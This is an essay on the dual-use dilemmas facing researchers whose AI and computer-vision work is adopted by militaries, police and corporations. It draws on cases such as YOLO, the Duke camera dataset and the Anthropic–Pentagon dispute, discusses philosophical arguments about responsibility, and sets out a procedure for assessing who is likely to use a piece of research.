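# Dual-use dilemmas for researchers whose ideas are adopted by powerful actors with harmful ends

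## What a dual-use dilemma is

A dual-use dilemma is a choice about whether to create or spread knowledge that has both good and bad uses, when the risk of bad use makes it unclear whether going ahead is acceptable. Nuclear physicists faced such choices in the first half of the twentieth century. Biologists have faced them over work on dangerous viruses, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face them now. Those who misuse the knowledge may be terrorists or criminals, but they may also be governments or large companies acting openly.

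One example is Joseph Redmon, who as a graduate student at the University of Washington co-created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast method for finding and labelling the objects in an image. At the end of *YOLOv3* (2018), the paper on its third version, Redmon and Farhadi hoped that most people would use computer vision for things like counting zebras in a national park. They also worried about its military uses and about companies harvesting personal data. They disclosed in a footnote that the US Office of Naval Research and Google were paying for the research, and they still put all the code online. In February 2020 Redmon announced that he had stopped working on computer vision, citing "military applications and privacy concerns", according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). In a post quoted by *Code No Evil*, a DeepLearning.AI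 news item, he wrote that he had seen "the impact my work was having". About two months later other developers released *YOLOv4* (2020), which was about 10% more accurate and 12% faster than Redmon's version and which anyone could train on a single ordinary graphics card.

### Three conditions

The definition above condenses one by the philosopher Thomas Douglas, who calls the situation the "dual-use problem". Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, sets three conditions:

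1. An agent is choosing whether to pursue a project or policy that will probably create new scientific knowledge or spread existing knowledge more widely.
2. People could use that knowledge in morally desirable ways and in morally undesirable ways.
3. The risk of undesirable use is serious enough that it is unclear whether the agent may morally go ahead.

The choice must concern knowledge, so a firm deciding whether to sell finished rifles does not face a dual-use dilemma; Douglas discusses arms makers only as an analogy. The agent must also still have a choice. By 2020, Redmon could decide whether to add to YOLOv3, but no longer whether the world would have it. The agent need not be a scientist. A journal editor deciding whether to publish a paper can face a dual-use dilemma, and so can a government deciding whether to censor a whole field.

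The requirement of mixed uses excludes knowledge that could only do harm, since it has no benefits to weigh against the risks. It excludes very little else, because almost any knowledge can help someone do something bad. A trigonometry textbook, for example, is useful to an artillery officer. The condition about serious risk therefore excludes most of the cases that aren't dilemmas, both work whose risks are trivial and work so dangerous that it clearly shouldn't go ahead.

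The doubt in that last condition is moral. A researcher might know exactly who will use a result and for what, and still not know whether the good outweighs the harm. Douglas adds that there are other things to weigh besides the uses. The knowledge may be worth having for its own sake, or the researcher may have promised to do the work or promised not to.

A dual-use problem can also exist without the researcher noticing it. Flores-Coronado, Alanis-Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, recount the case of a team that used AI to design medicines and discovered that its models could also generate compounds suited to chemical weapons. The team wrote afterwards that "the thought had never struck us".

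"Misuse" here means morally undesirable use, which is different from military use. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) separate two senses of "dual-use" that people often confuse. Export-control officials use the term for technology with both civilian and military applications. In wider debates, it means technology that has a good purpose but could also be used for harm. Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones with Betaflight, a free flight-control program. This is a military use, but whether it is a misuse depends on what one thinks of Ukraine's war effort. A police force that tracks a religious minority with cameras is using them for a civilian purpose, but many people would call it a grave misuse. Douglas's definition does not settle such questions, so two researchers with the same facts can disagree about whether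 they have a dilemma.

### What the researcher hands over

A researcher may contribute an idea, a paper, code, a dataset, a trained model or advice. The type of contribution determines how much work the recipient still has to do and how much control the researcher keeps.

| Form | What the recipient must still supply | What the author can restrict | What the author can recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
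| Idea | Method, code, data, testing | Only whether to tell anyone | Nothing |
| Paper | Engineering, data, any missing details | Level of detail, timing | The journal's endorsement, but not what readers have learned |
| Code | Data, computers, adaptation | Who receives it, licence terms | The official copy, but not other people's copies |
| Dataset | A model and the means to train it | Who receives it, terms of use | The official copy, but not other people's copies |
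| Trained model, downloadable | A computer and some skill | Built-in safeguards, licence terms | Nothing, once others have copied it |
| Trained model, hosted by its developer | A request | Users, purposes, volume | All future access |
| Advice | Depends on the advice | Whom to advise, and on what | Future help, but not past help |

Righetti and Boulanin describe a theoretical paper as less "misuse ready" than a mature software package because the paper takes more effort to turn into something harmful. Making work openly available does not by itself remove that effort. They point out that even people with technical expertise may be unable to use code and data that lack proper testing and documentation.

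Trained models take up two rows because the same model can sit at either end of the scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range from models only the developer can access, through models that outsiders can query or adapt over the internet, to models whose weights (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download, and then to models released with their data and code as well. A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse and cut users off. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, contrasts this with downloadable weights, which the developer cannot recall and whose safeguards a skilled user can remove. Those safeguards may still deter casual misusers.

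Datasets are easy to overlook as a dual-use risk because recordings do nothing by themselves. In March 2014 researchers at Duke University set up eight cameras on campus and recorded students walking between lectures. They published the footage in 2016 for research on tracking people from one camera to the next. *Duke MTMC*, an online investigation, reviewed more than 100 papers that had used the footage. More than twice as many of the citations came from China as from the United States, and some of the papers had links to the Chinese military or to companies that supply technology for monitoring Uighur Muslims. In a letter of clarification and apology quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), Carlo Tomasi, who helped create the dataset, wrote, "I have never worked on facial recognition." That may well be true, but the focus of his own research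 did not limit what others could do with the footage.

### How powerful actors differ from lone attackers

Discussions of dual-use research often focus on terrorists or small groups. Some of the usual precautions work badly against a powerful actor, meaning a state or large corporation with its own experts, money and legal or market power.

A powerful actor needs less from a paper than others do. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) reports that Ukraine took publicly available AI models and trained them on classified battlefield data. The think-tank study behind that story, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes how military authorities can select relevant data and let companies train models on it inside a protected environment. Its author,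 Kateryna Bondar, says the resulting systems often need one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. The original developers could have left a good deal out of their publications without stopping this, because the state supplied the scarce data itself.

Small groups usually lack such resources, though AI is supplying some of what they lack. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by the AI company Anthropic about a cell in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket and two sets of longer-range missiles. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers, and ran several copies at once, each with a separate job.

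Powerful actors can also get a capability in other ways. Commey notes that a state agency or a rich competitor might steal a model's weights, train an imitation on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or turn to a comparable foreign model. In his model of release decisions, an actor that cannot get a capability from its developer finds a substitute at an average rate of λ per year. If the capability is worth *q* to that actor, its expected gain from an open release, looking *t* years ahead, is *q* × e^(−λ*t*). For sophisticated adversaries Commey uses a rate of 0.95, or an average wait of roughly a year. After two years, the release has given them only about 15% of *q*, because they would probably have had a substitute by then anyway. For an opportunist with no other route, λ is close to zero and the release accounts for nearly the whole gain. The rate is an assumption, and nobody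 has measured it, but the exact figure does not change the general result that withholding mostly delays actors with no other route.

Identity checks have a related weakness. Under controlled access, a researcher gives the work only to people who have passed a check or accepted conditions. A lone attacker has to lie to get through, but a government laboratory or a large firm can apply under its own name, with real credentials and a respectable purpose, and later pass the work to another department. When the state runs the check, as it does for export licences and security clearances, the researcher is asking the likely user to decide who counts as a safe user.

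Powerful actors may also try to compel a developer to provide its technology. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to take the software on the government's terms. It is uncertain whether the act allows this. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that it depends on what exactly the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides.

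The government applied the supply-chain label, and Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorised. The court thus treated the developer's continuing control over its model, which is what makes restriction possible, as a reason to consider the developer a risk.

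Even without a law to back them, companies can apply pressure by hiring researchers, buying start-ups and paying for university work. Redmon's funders included two of the kinds of organisation whose use of computer vision worried him.

The Pentagon dispute was also about uses that the government regarded as legal. When the threat is a lone attacker, the law is usually on the researcher's side, and the researcher can report a suspicious request to the police. That is little help when the user is a ministry acting within its powers. Defenders of the government's position can fairly ask why an unelected supplier should decide how a country defends itself. The reply is that the law permits many things a decent person would refuse to help with, and often lags behind new technology.

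Powerful actors are easier to deal with in one respect because they are easier to find. Investigators could trace the Duke footage because its users published papers and named their institutions. Unlike an anonymous attacker, a ministry or a large company can sign a contract, appear in court and suffer embarrassment.

### Continue, restrict or withdraw

A researcher in this position can respond in three basic ways. The first is to continue, perhaps with a warning attached, as Redmon and Farhadi did in 2018. The second is to restrict the work by releasing less of it, releasing it later, choosing who receives it or setting conditions, as the drug-design team did when it limited access to the details of its model. The third is to withdraw by retracting published work, leaving a line of research or leaving an employer. Withdrawal can be partial, as with Redmon, who returned to AI research and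 now works at the research institute Ai2 on models for environmental and humanitarian groups.

Righetti and Boulanin borrow a slightly different list from risk management: accept the risk, mitigate it, avoid it or transfer it. Accepting, mitigating and avoiding correspond roughly to continuing, restricting and withdrawing. Transferring means alerting colleagues or the authorities, which a researcher can do alongside any of the other three. Transferring the risk is much less useful when the authorities themselves plan the harm.

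Douglas thinks that anyone in a dual-use dilemma has a duty to address it. One way is to carry out a use assessment, which means trying to work out how the knowledge is likely to be used and deciding, partly on that basis, whether to proceed. Another is to escape the dilemma by changing the situation, for instance by finding a safeguard that blocks the bad uses but not the good ones. Some scientists deny that they have this duty, a view Douglas calls scientific isolationism.

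For those who accept the duty, the choice between continuing, restricting and withdrawing breaks down into smaller decisions, which come in roughly this order:

1. Are the uses of the work the researcher's business, and by what standard should the researcher judge them?
2. Who is likely to use the work, and for what?
3. How much difference does this contribution make, compared with what would happen without it?
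4. How far does the researcher answer for harm that other people choose to do?
5. What should the researcher release, when, and to whom?
6. What conditions should come with it?
7. When is it time to withdraw the work, change direction, leave an employer or act jointly with others?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may conclude that holding back would prevent almost nothing, because a rival would publish the same result within months, and still think it wrong to take part. But early decisions, especially about what to release, limit later ones. The paper in which Redmon and Farhadi asked, "What are we going to do with these detectors now that we have them?" also told readers where to download the code.

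## Whether researchers must judge the uses of their work, and by what standard

Scientific isolationism is the view that researchers may decide what to study and publish without morally appraising how people will probably use the results. If it is correct, Redmon never needed to ask who was using YOLO. Scientists have rarely stated the view outright, but Douglas finds it implied in a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that the argument about what to do with it comes after the technical success. The remark literally describes how scientists behave, but Douglas takes it to mean that they are morally permitted to behave that way, because Oppenheimer was partly answering moral criticism.

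After *Time* magazine ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section, the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin objected that missile development was technology and engineering, not science. He said the use and misuse of knowledge "is the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists".

Douglas distinguishes full isolationism from a restricted version. Under full isolationism, nobody has to assess likely uses, not even governments, funders or universities. Restricted isolationism exempts only individual researchers and research groups, so others may still have to assess those uses. Oppenheimer and Guillemin may have meant only the restricted version, since neither exempted governments. Both versions differ from the claim that the state should leave scientists free to choose their own research. For example, a virologist can oppose all censorship of virology and still think it wrong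 to publish a particular paper.

### The value of knowledge and the uncertainty of its uses

Douglas starts with a presumption against isolationism. Most people think a company that sells a cleaning chemical should care whether a customer is buying it to make illegal drugs. Scientific knowledge also has good and bad uses, so anyone who wants to treat it differently needs a reason.

One possible reason to excuse researchers from judging the uses of their work is that knowledge is valuable in itself. Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that scientific work must be done "for itself, for the beauty of science". Douglas does not deny that knowledge has this value, but it doesn't follow that nothing else counts. The value of knowledge would have to outrank every good or bad effect of using it, and a society that believed this would pay for hospitals and schools only so far as they helped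 science. Curie's own example does not go that far. She was talking about radium, which turned out to be useful in hospitals, and she defended pure research partly because it might benefit humanity later.

Another reason is that researchers don't know what they will find or what other people will do with it. An isolationist might conclude that prediction is futile. Douglas replies with a case in which there is a clear route from a result to a weapon, and clear evidence that some group wants that weapon. Misuse is then more likely than it would be without the route or the group, so predicting it has some value.

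A more careful isolationist might say that prediction is possible but not worth the effort. Assessing every experiment would indeed take a lot of a scientist's time, but Douglas suggests that a specialist agency could do most of this work, and that rules of thumb take almost no effort to apply. One is that research with obvious applications in warfare is more likely than other research to be used by the military. He also compares the researcher to a government deciding whether local firms may sell arms to rebels in a civil war. Few people think the government may ignore the question just because nobody can say who will have the weapons in ten years.

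The comparison is more convincing for applied research than for basic research, as Douglas accepts. It is also more convincing for publishing than for starting a project, because a researcher who has finished the work at least knows what the result is.

### Leaving the judgement to regulators

Apart from replaceability, the best argument for isolationism appeals to a division of moral labour. People can sometimes achieve moral goals more efficiently by taking on different responsibilities. A defence lawyer argues for the client without weighing the other side's interests, because the court is responsible for reaching a fair verdict. A doctor does the best for the patient in the room, while others allocate the health budget. Similarly, regulators could assess the uses of research while scientists pursued the truth within limits the regulators set. This would avoid duplicate assessments, leave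 security work to people trained in it, and let one body judge a whole class of research at once.

Douglas thinks this is the most promising argument for restricted isolationism, but that it fails. The arrangement works only if the regulators do their job. Even if they do, it would be safer for scientists to make a quick check in the rare cases where the risk is clear and severe, since this would take little effort and might catch something the regulators had missed. Researchers may therefore be free to ignore uses most of the time, but not in a dual-use dilemma, which by definition involves a serious risk.

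Scientists also have a practical reason to consider how their work might be used, because they usually know about their results first and a regulator can't assess a result it has not heard of. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher Heather Douglas calls it negligent not to think about plausible harmful effects, and reckless to recognise them and do nothing. Her example is research that makes viruses more transmissible or more deadly. Researchers can't say that keeping the virus secure is someone else's job, because laboratories make mistakes, and because others could use a published method to make the virus even if the original samples were secure.

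In practice, regulators leave large gaps. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) approve research on human subjects. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it reviews. A board reviewing a project like the Duke recordings would consider the students' consent and privacy, but not whether somebody might later use the resulting software to track people in other countries.

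The European Union's AI Act has two gaps of this kind. It does not apply to AI systems developed solely for scientific research, or to those designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024), a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency. The military exclusion, quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. In *Recital 24*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the lawmakers give their reason, which is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military uses. That may be right for states, but international law provides no body that an individual researcher can ask to assess a paper.

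Universities often leave individual researchers to judge the uses of their work. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that universities treat military grants, licences and partnerships as matters of personal preference, and that researchers who resist face career penalties and lose resources.

Scientific bodies have offered to fill some of the gaps themselves. In Germany, the national academy of sciences and the main research funder proposed that existing research ethics committees also review work with security risks, while the German Ethics Council wanted national legislation. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argues for combining self-regulation with legal oversight, partly because scientists who regulate themselves tend to avoid restricting research. Another difficulty is that the committees usually need a judge, a medical ethicist, three clinicians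 and some expertise in statistics, but do not need anyone who knows about weapons or terrorism.

When nobody else assesses how their work will be used, researchers lose their excuse for not doing so. They still don't have to do everything an oversight agency would, because the earlier point about the burden of assessment still holds. A sensible minimum is to do a quick check of any work with an obvious route to serious harm and, if the check turns something up, to look more closely with help from people in other fields.

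The division of labour also fails when the regulator is the user. A defence lawyer can argue one side and leave justice to the court only because the prosecutor is not also the judge. A defence ministry that pays for a targeting system, keeps the results secret and certifies its own use as lawful is like a prosecutor who is also the judge. Its assessment is still worth hearing, because it knows about plans that researchers can't see, but it has an interest in the answer. Researchers can rely on the assessment more if someone else can overrule the ministry, such as a court or a legislative committee with access to the secrets.

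### Four standards for calling a use wrong

A researcher who accepts the duty to assess how their work is used also needs a standard for judging those uses. Without one, "misuse" could mean nothing more than use by people the researcher dislikes. The police force that uses cameras to track a religious minority is a good test of any proposed standard, because this use is civilian and may be legal locally.

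**Legality** is the easiest standard to apply because laws are public and don't depend on the researcher's politics. NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics*, which covers papers submitted to one of the main machine-learning conferences, prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". This standard is useful against criminals but much weaker against states, which can change the law. The police tracking passes if the legislature has authorised it. NeurIPS does not treat the law as final either, since its code allows for authors who could not comply with the law because of human rights violations, though they must supply additional information.

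**Internationally recognised human rights** provide a standard that doesn't depend on what one legislature permits. NeurIPS strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people's rights to privacy, speech, health, liberty, security, legal personhood, or freedom of conscience or religion. Tracking a religious minority threatens several of these at once. But this standard is broad. Almost any advance in computer vision could help someone invade privacy, and the police will say that they are protecting security, which is also on the list. The standard identifies the interests that matter and requires the user to justify overriding them, but people still have to weigh those interests. It also helps less with war, in which soldiers may sometimes lawfully kill. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, allows papers on applications such as weapons but expects them to discuss the risks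 thoughtfully.

**Just-war principles** were made for that problem. They set conditions for when a state may use force and how it may fight, for instance by requiring it to spare civilians. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* applies them to peacetime, when most researchers make their decisions. It accepts the philosopher Cécile Fabre's view that a state may keep an army to protect people from violent attacks on their basic rights. But the state must also prepare in ways that reduce the risk of starting unjust wars or fighting unjustly. Rules about particular weapons are simpler. NeurIPS, for example, rejects research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". A reviewer can often apply that rule just by reading the paper, but it would not have excluded YOLO, whose goal was to detect objects, and it does not cover policing.

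The researcher's own conscience has some international recognition as a standard. UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which member states adopted in 2017, includes a right to withdraw from projects that undermine human welfare, dignity or human rights, or that are "dual use", if the researcher's "conscience so dictates". It also recommends that employers protect researchers from retribution. Researchers can rely on conscience to decide whether to take part, but it can't prove that a use is wrong, because two honest researchers may disagree. Refusing to help a government is also far from enough to stop it.

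A researcher who morally objects to a use of their work should be able to say who is wronged and how, and should be willing to apply the same reasoning in their own country. Someone who objects to facial recognition in Chinese cities but not in London needs to point to a relevant difference, such as what happens to the people the cameras identify.

Of the four standards, human rights seem the best main standard for policing and surveillance, and just-war principles for armed force. Legality is a useful first check, and conscience applies only to the researcher's own participation.

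### The case for deferring to an elected government

People who agree on these standards will still disagree about cases, so somebody has to decide. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), which discusses Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, argues that the use of AI to identify bombing targets should depend on lawmakers, international agreements and the voting public, not on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". The same reasoning applies to researchers, who are also unelected. If a few people with rare skills could each block a policy that voters had chosen, the country would be less democratic, however good their motives.

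The military ethicist Jai Galliott goes further in a written exchange with the philosopher John Forge, *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). He argues from a social contract, the idea that members of a society have obligations to one another in return for its protection. On this view, people with the skill to prevent harm have a positive duty to do so, and it may be wrong for a designer to refuse work that everyone else has sanctioned. If the public does not endorse the war or the weapon, politicians are responsible for that. Galliott also thinks that conscientious designers can make weapons less terrible, for example with a missile that might recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort its strike. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* similarly warns that separating public science from defence may only drive the same research into secrecy.

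Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, sets out the official American argument about authoritarian rivals. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Defense Department warned that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with obsolete systems and weaker alliances, and would threaten "societies that have been built upon individual freedoms". It also warned that Chinese and Russian investment could erode America's military advantage. The department needs the cooperation of private companies because they pay for most AI development, which was not true of many earlier military technologies. The moral core of the argument is that scientists in free countries can refuse military work much more safely than scientists in dictatorships can, so if refusal becomes normal among them, free countries will fall behind.

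The public seems to accept a good deal of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents judged six military uses of AI that differed in how automated they were and whether they involved lethal force. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but people did not reject military AI as a whole. A researcher therefore can't claim to speak for the public in refusing all military work, though refusing only to help machines kill on their own would be closer to public opinion.

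### The case against deferring

An elected government has the authority to decide what the state will do, but this does not mean that every citizen has a duty to volunteer help. A country can decide to have an army without obliging every engineer to work for it, and an engineer who declines has not overruled the voters. If the use is secret, the voters may not know about it, and the people bombed are often foreigners who had no vote. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* leaves the decision to legislatures, treaties and publics, which is different from deferring to a defence ministry that acts before any of them has decided.

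The argument about rivals is weaker when the contribution is a publication, because researchers in Beijing and Moscow can read an open paper as soon as researchers in Washington can. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore give the work privately to their own government, or not do it at all, rather than publish it. A Chinese researcher can make the same argument about the United States, and each country's progress then gives the other a reason to hurry. This doesn't refute the argument, since one side may still be much more dangerous than the other, but it makes agreements between rivals more valuable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers should take a leading role in arms control research, including new ways of verifying agreements, instead of leaving the problem to officials.

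Forge makes the most sweeping argument against helping. He thinks that nobody should do weapons research at all, for any government. The argument in his debate with Galliott runs roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to harm people without justification, and the only justification is preventing at least as much harm.
2. The same is true of providing new means to harm.
3. A weapon is a means to harm, because killing or harming is its primary purpose, the thing its designer intends it to do.
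4. A design can be copied many times, in places and decades that the designer can't foresee.
5. The designer therefore can't have good reason to believe that the weapon will have only justified uses.
6. So it is wrong to design weapons.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth step. Forge argues that nobody who designs a weapon can limit its use to the war for which they designed it. Soviet factories supplied T-34 tanks to fight Nazi Germany, which Forge thinks was clearly justified, but the Soviet army also used T-34s to suppress the East German uprising in 1953 and the Hungarian revolution in 1956. German killing squads in the Second World War carried a carbine that Paul Mauser had designed in 1898, though Forge does not blame Mauser for those murders.

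Forge's view of weapons research has become stricter over time. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he already held that no weapon is inherently defensive, but he allowed weapons research given a "strong assurance" of just use in a just cause. In *The Case Against Weapons Research* (2014), he argued that the usual appeal to defence and deterrence does not justify such research. According to Leveringhaus's review of Forge's 2019 book on the subject, Forge holds that developing weapons is neither permissible nor excusable. Forge accepts that some wars justify making and using weapons, so his argument does not rely on pacifism.

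Galliott replies that by this argument it would also be wrong to design cars, because they kill people, and nobody thinks it is. Forge has a good answer, which is that killing is not the primary purpose of a car.

A more serious problem is that the fifth step applies a far stricter test than the first. The first step requires a weapon to prevent at least as much harm as it causes, while the fifth requires it to have *only* justified uses. A design that helped to defeat Hitler and later helped to crush two uprisings might fail the second test but pass the first. Forge could reply, correctly, that nobody can add up the harm over fifty years, but this leaves it uncertain whether the designer did wrong. Forge moves from uncertainty to a prohibition because he believes that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, so abstaining is always morally safe. Most of his disagreement with Galliott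 is about this belief, since Galliott thinks there is a duty to prevent harm and that abstaining can therefore be wrong too.

Forge's rule against designing means to harm does not cover ordinary dual-use research such as YOLO, whose primary purpose was to find objects. But his point about copying applies to any published method, and even more strongly to software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

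### A defensive use and an offensive use

Ukraine's use of autonomous drones against the Russian invasion is about as strong a case for helping as a researcher is likely to meet. Ukraine is defending itself, so the democratic argument and just-war principles both support helping. Forge could approve of a factory that builds more drones to an existing design, as he approves of the T-34 factories, but not of a researcher who designs a better guidance system. That is hard to accept if the better system would save a town. Still, Forge is right that the same system would guide a Russian drone equally well. This is a good reason to give the work to Ukraine under controls instead of posting it online, but not to refuse to help.

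The American air strikes on Iran in 2026 are a harder case. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI helped select the targets, that this let the United States hit an unprecedented number of them in a short time, and that civilians died. An elected government ordered the strikes, so the argument for deference applies. But according to an NBC News headline cited in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, lawmakers were calling for oversight of this use of AI, so a researcher who wanted to defer to elected officials would have to choose which ones. An election also doesn't show that a war has a just cause or that anyone checked the targets properly. Jungherr and colleagues note that time pressure can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful", and speed was reportedly AI's main contribution.

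A researcher asked to improve such a system could reasonably refuse until someone independent of the military had examined how it chose targets and who died as a result. Galliott's view that politicians answer for wars would not fully excuse a researcher who went ahead without asking. He accepts that when an autonomous weapon kills innocent people, its designer keeps some responsibility, because the designer knew that the programming might be imperfect or that someone might misuse the weapon.

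## Foreseeing who will use the work and for what

A researcher who accepts the duty to judge how people will use their work still has to find out who is likely to use it. Uncertainty does not excuse them from looking, as Douglas argued, but it limits what they can expect to find. They can realistically aim for a conclusion such as "city police will probably use this within a few years, because they already buy a similar product", which gives a user, a use, a rough likelihood and a reason. "This could be misused for surveillance" is true of so much research that it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

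### A procedure for use assessment

A use assessment can follow four steps:

1. List the people and organisations that have a motive to use the work. Those already doing the same thing slowly or expensively are the easiest to find.
2. For each of them, name the step in their project that the work would supply.
3. Ask what else they would need, such as data, equipment, skilled staff, money or legal permission.
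4. Find the nearest earlier work and look for who uses it now.

Looking for current users matters most because it replaces guesses with evidence. Researchers should go through the list before starting a project and again before publishing.

### Applying it to a person-tracking algorithm

Suppose a university group has written an algorithm that recognises the same person on different cameras by build and clothing, without using the face. The group hopes hospitals will use it to find patients with dementia who wander off. Researchers call this task person re-identification. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) reports about 150 papers on it in 2015 and almost 600 in 2019.

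Others besides hospitals have reasons to follow people from one camera to the next. Police forces want to trace suspects, and shops want to know how customers move around. A security ministry may want to track dissidents or a minority, and a stalker wants to find one particular person. There is good evidence for the ministry's motive, since Acharya and colleagues cite reports that security forces in the Chinese region of Xinjiang use facial recognition to monitor 13 million Uighurs.

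A tracking system has to film people, detect them in each image, match them across cameras, attach names to them and let someone search the results. The group's algorithm does only the matching, so how much it helps depends on whether matching is the system's weakest step. On one standard test, which uses six cameras in a supermarket, accuracy improved from 2014 to 2019 and then levelled off at 95%. A police force would gain little from another percentage point on that test, but it might gain a great deal from a method that kept working on unfamiliar cameras or at night.

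Acharya and colleagues say a user would also need cameras, the ability to collect and interpret data from many sources, and institutions that permit the monitoring. The stalker has no network of cameras, so the algorithm is nearly useless to them, but a police force may already have almost everything it needs. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes software for "real-time crime centers" that lets American police pool immense amounts of data. Police can also get help putting names to faces. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that Milwaukee police were considering trading 2.5 million jail booking photos to software companies for facial recognition licences worth $24,000.

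The nearest existing product is Veritone's Track, which follows people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. Track had 400 customers, including police forces, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025). It lets them get around laws that restrict facial recognition. Lawyers at the US Department of Justice have used it in criminal investigations, according to Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes*. The nearest earlier research includes the Duke footage, which has links to suppliers of technology for monitoring Uighurs.

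Records of how people use a product can be more informative than its advertised purpose. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 logs in which police used "loitering" labels to pull up footage of people in cars and on foot. A researcher trying to predict how police would use the cameras would probably have thought of searches for murder suspects instead.

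The group can now conclude that police use is very likely, because police already use a similar product. Use by a repressive ministry is likely enough to plan for, and use by stalkers is unlikely unless somebody sells tracking as a service. The group should assess hospital use in the same way. If no hospital has asked for such a system or has staff to respond to its alerts, the good use may be less likely than the bad ones.

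### Finding the present users

Researchers can seldom trace a paper to a weapon or surveillance system, because the records needed are rarely public unless a whistleblower releases them. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, instead examined 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched each sponsor's website for military or surveillance products, including surveillance sold under names such as "smart cities". They then searched the web for the sponsor's name together with "military", "defence" or "surveillance", and checked six public databases, including Surveillance Watch and a register of arms producers. A research group could check its own funders and partners in the same way.

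Garcia and Katirai found that 44% of the sponsors had military or surveillance ties, and about 30% of those did not advertise the connection. These figures describe companies rather than papers, and a firm with a defence contract may sponsor a conference mainly to recruit people for other work. The researchers say their data cannot show that sponsorship led to any particular use.

One of Garcia and Katirai's cases shows how a sponsor can help reveal a likely use. In 2020, 151 participants entered a competition to reduce gender and skin colour bias in face recognition, run by a conference workshop on fairness in the field. AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, paid for the prizes and labelled the images. Its main clients include the Israeli authorities, and its systems operate across the occupied Palestinian territory. Facial recognition tends to be less accurate for people who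 are not white, so a company that monitors Arab communities has its own reason to want less bias. Garcia and Katirai do not show that AnyVision used any of the winning entries, but participants could have foreseen the possibility by looking up its customers.

### What patents show about surveillance

A much larger study, *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), collected more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer-vision conference, covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The final version of this preprint appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

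The team read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line. Of the papers, 90% extracted data about humans, and 71% dealt with bodies or body parts such as faces. For the patents, the figures were 86% and 65%. Only 1% of each dealt solely with non-human data. The team defined human data broadly enough to include pictures of homes, offices or streets. They sampled only papers that at least one patent cites, so the 90% does not describe computer vision as a whole.

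For the full collection, the team used an automatic word search that classed a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list. By this measure, at least one surveillance patent cited 50% of patent-cited papers from the 1990s, compared with 79% from the 2010s. The number of patent-cited papers also grew, from 664 to 2,327, so the number cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from roughly 330 to 1,840.

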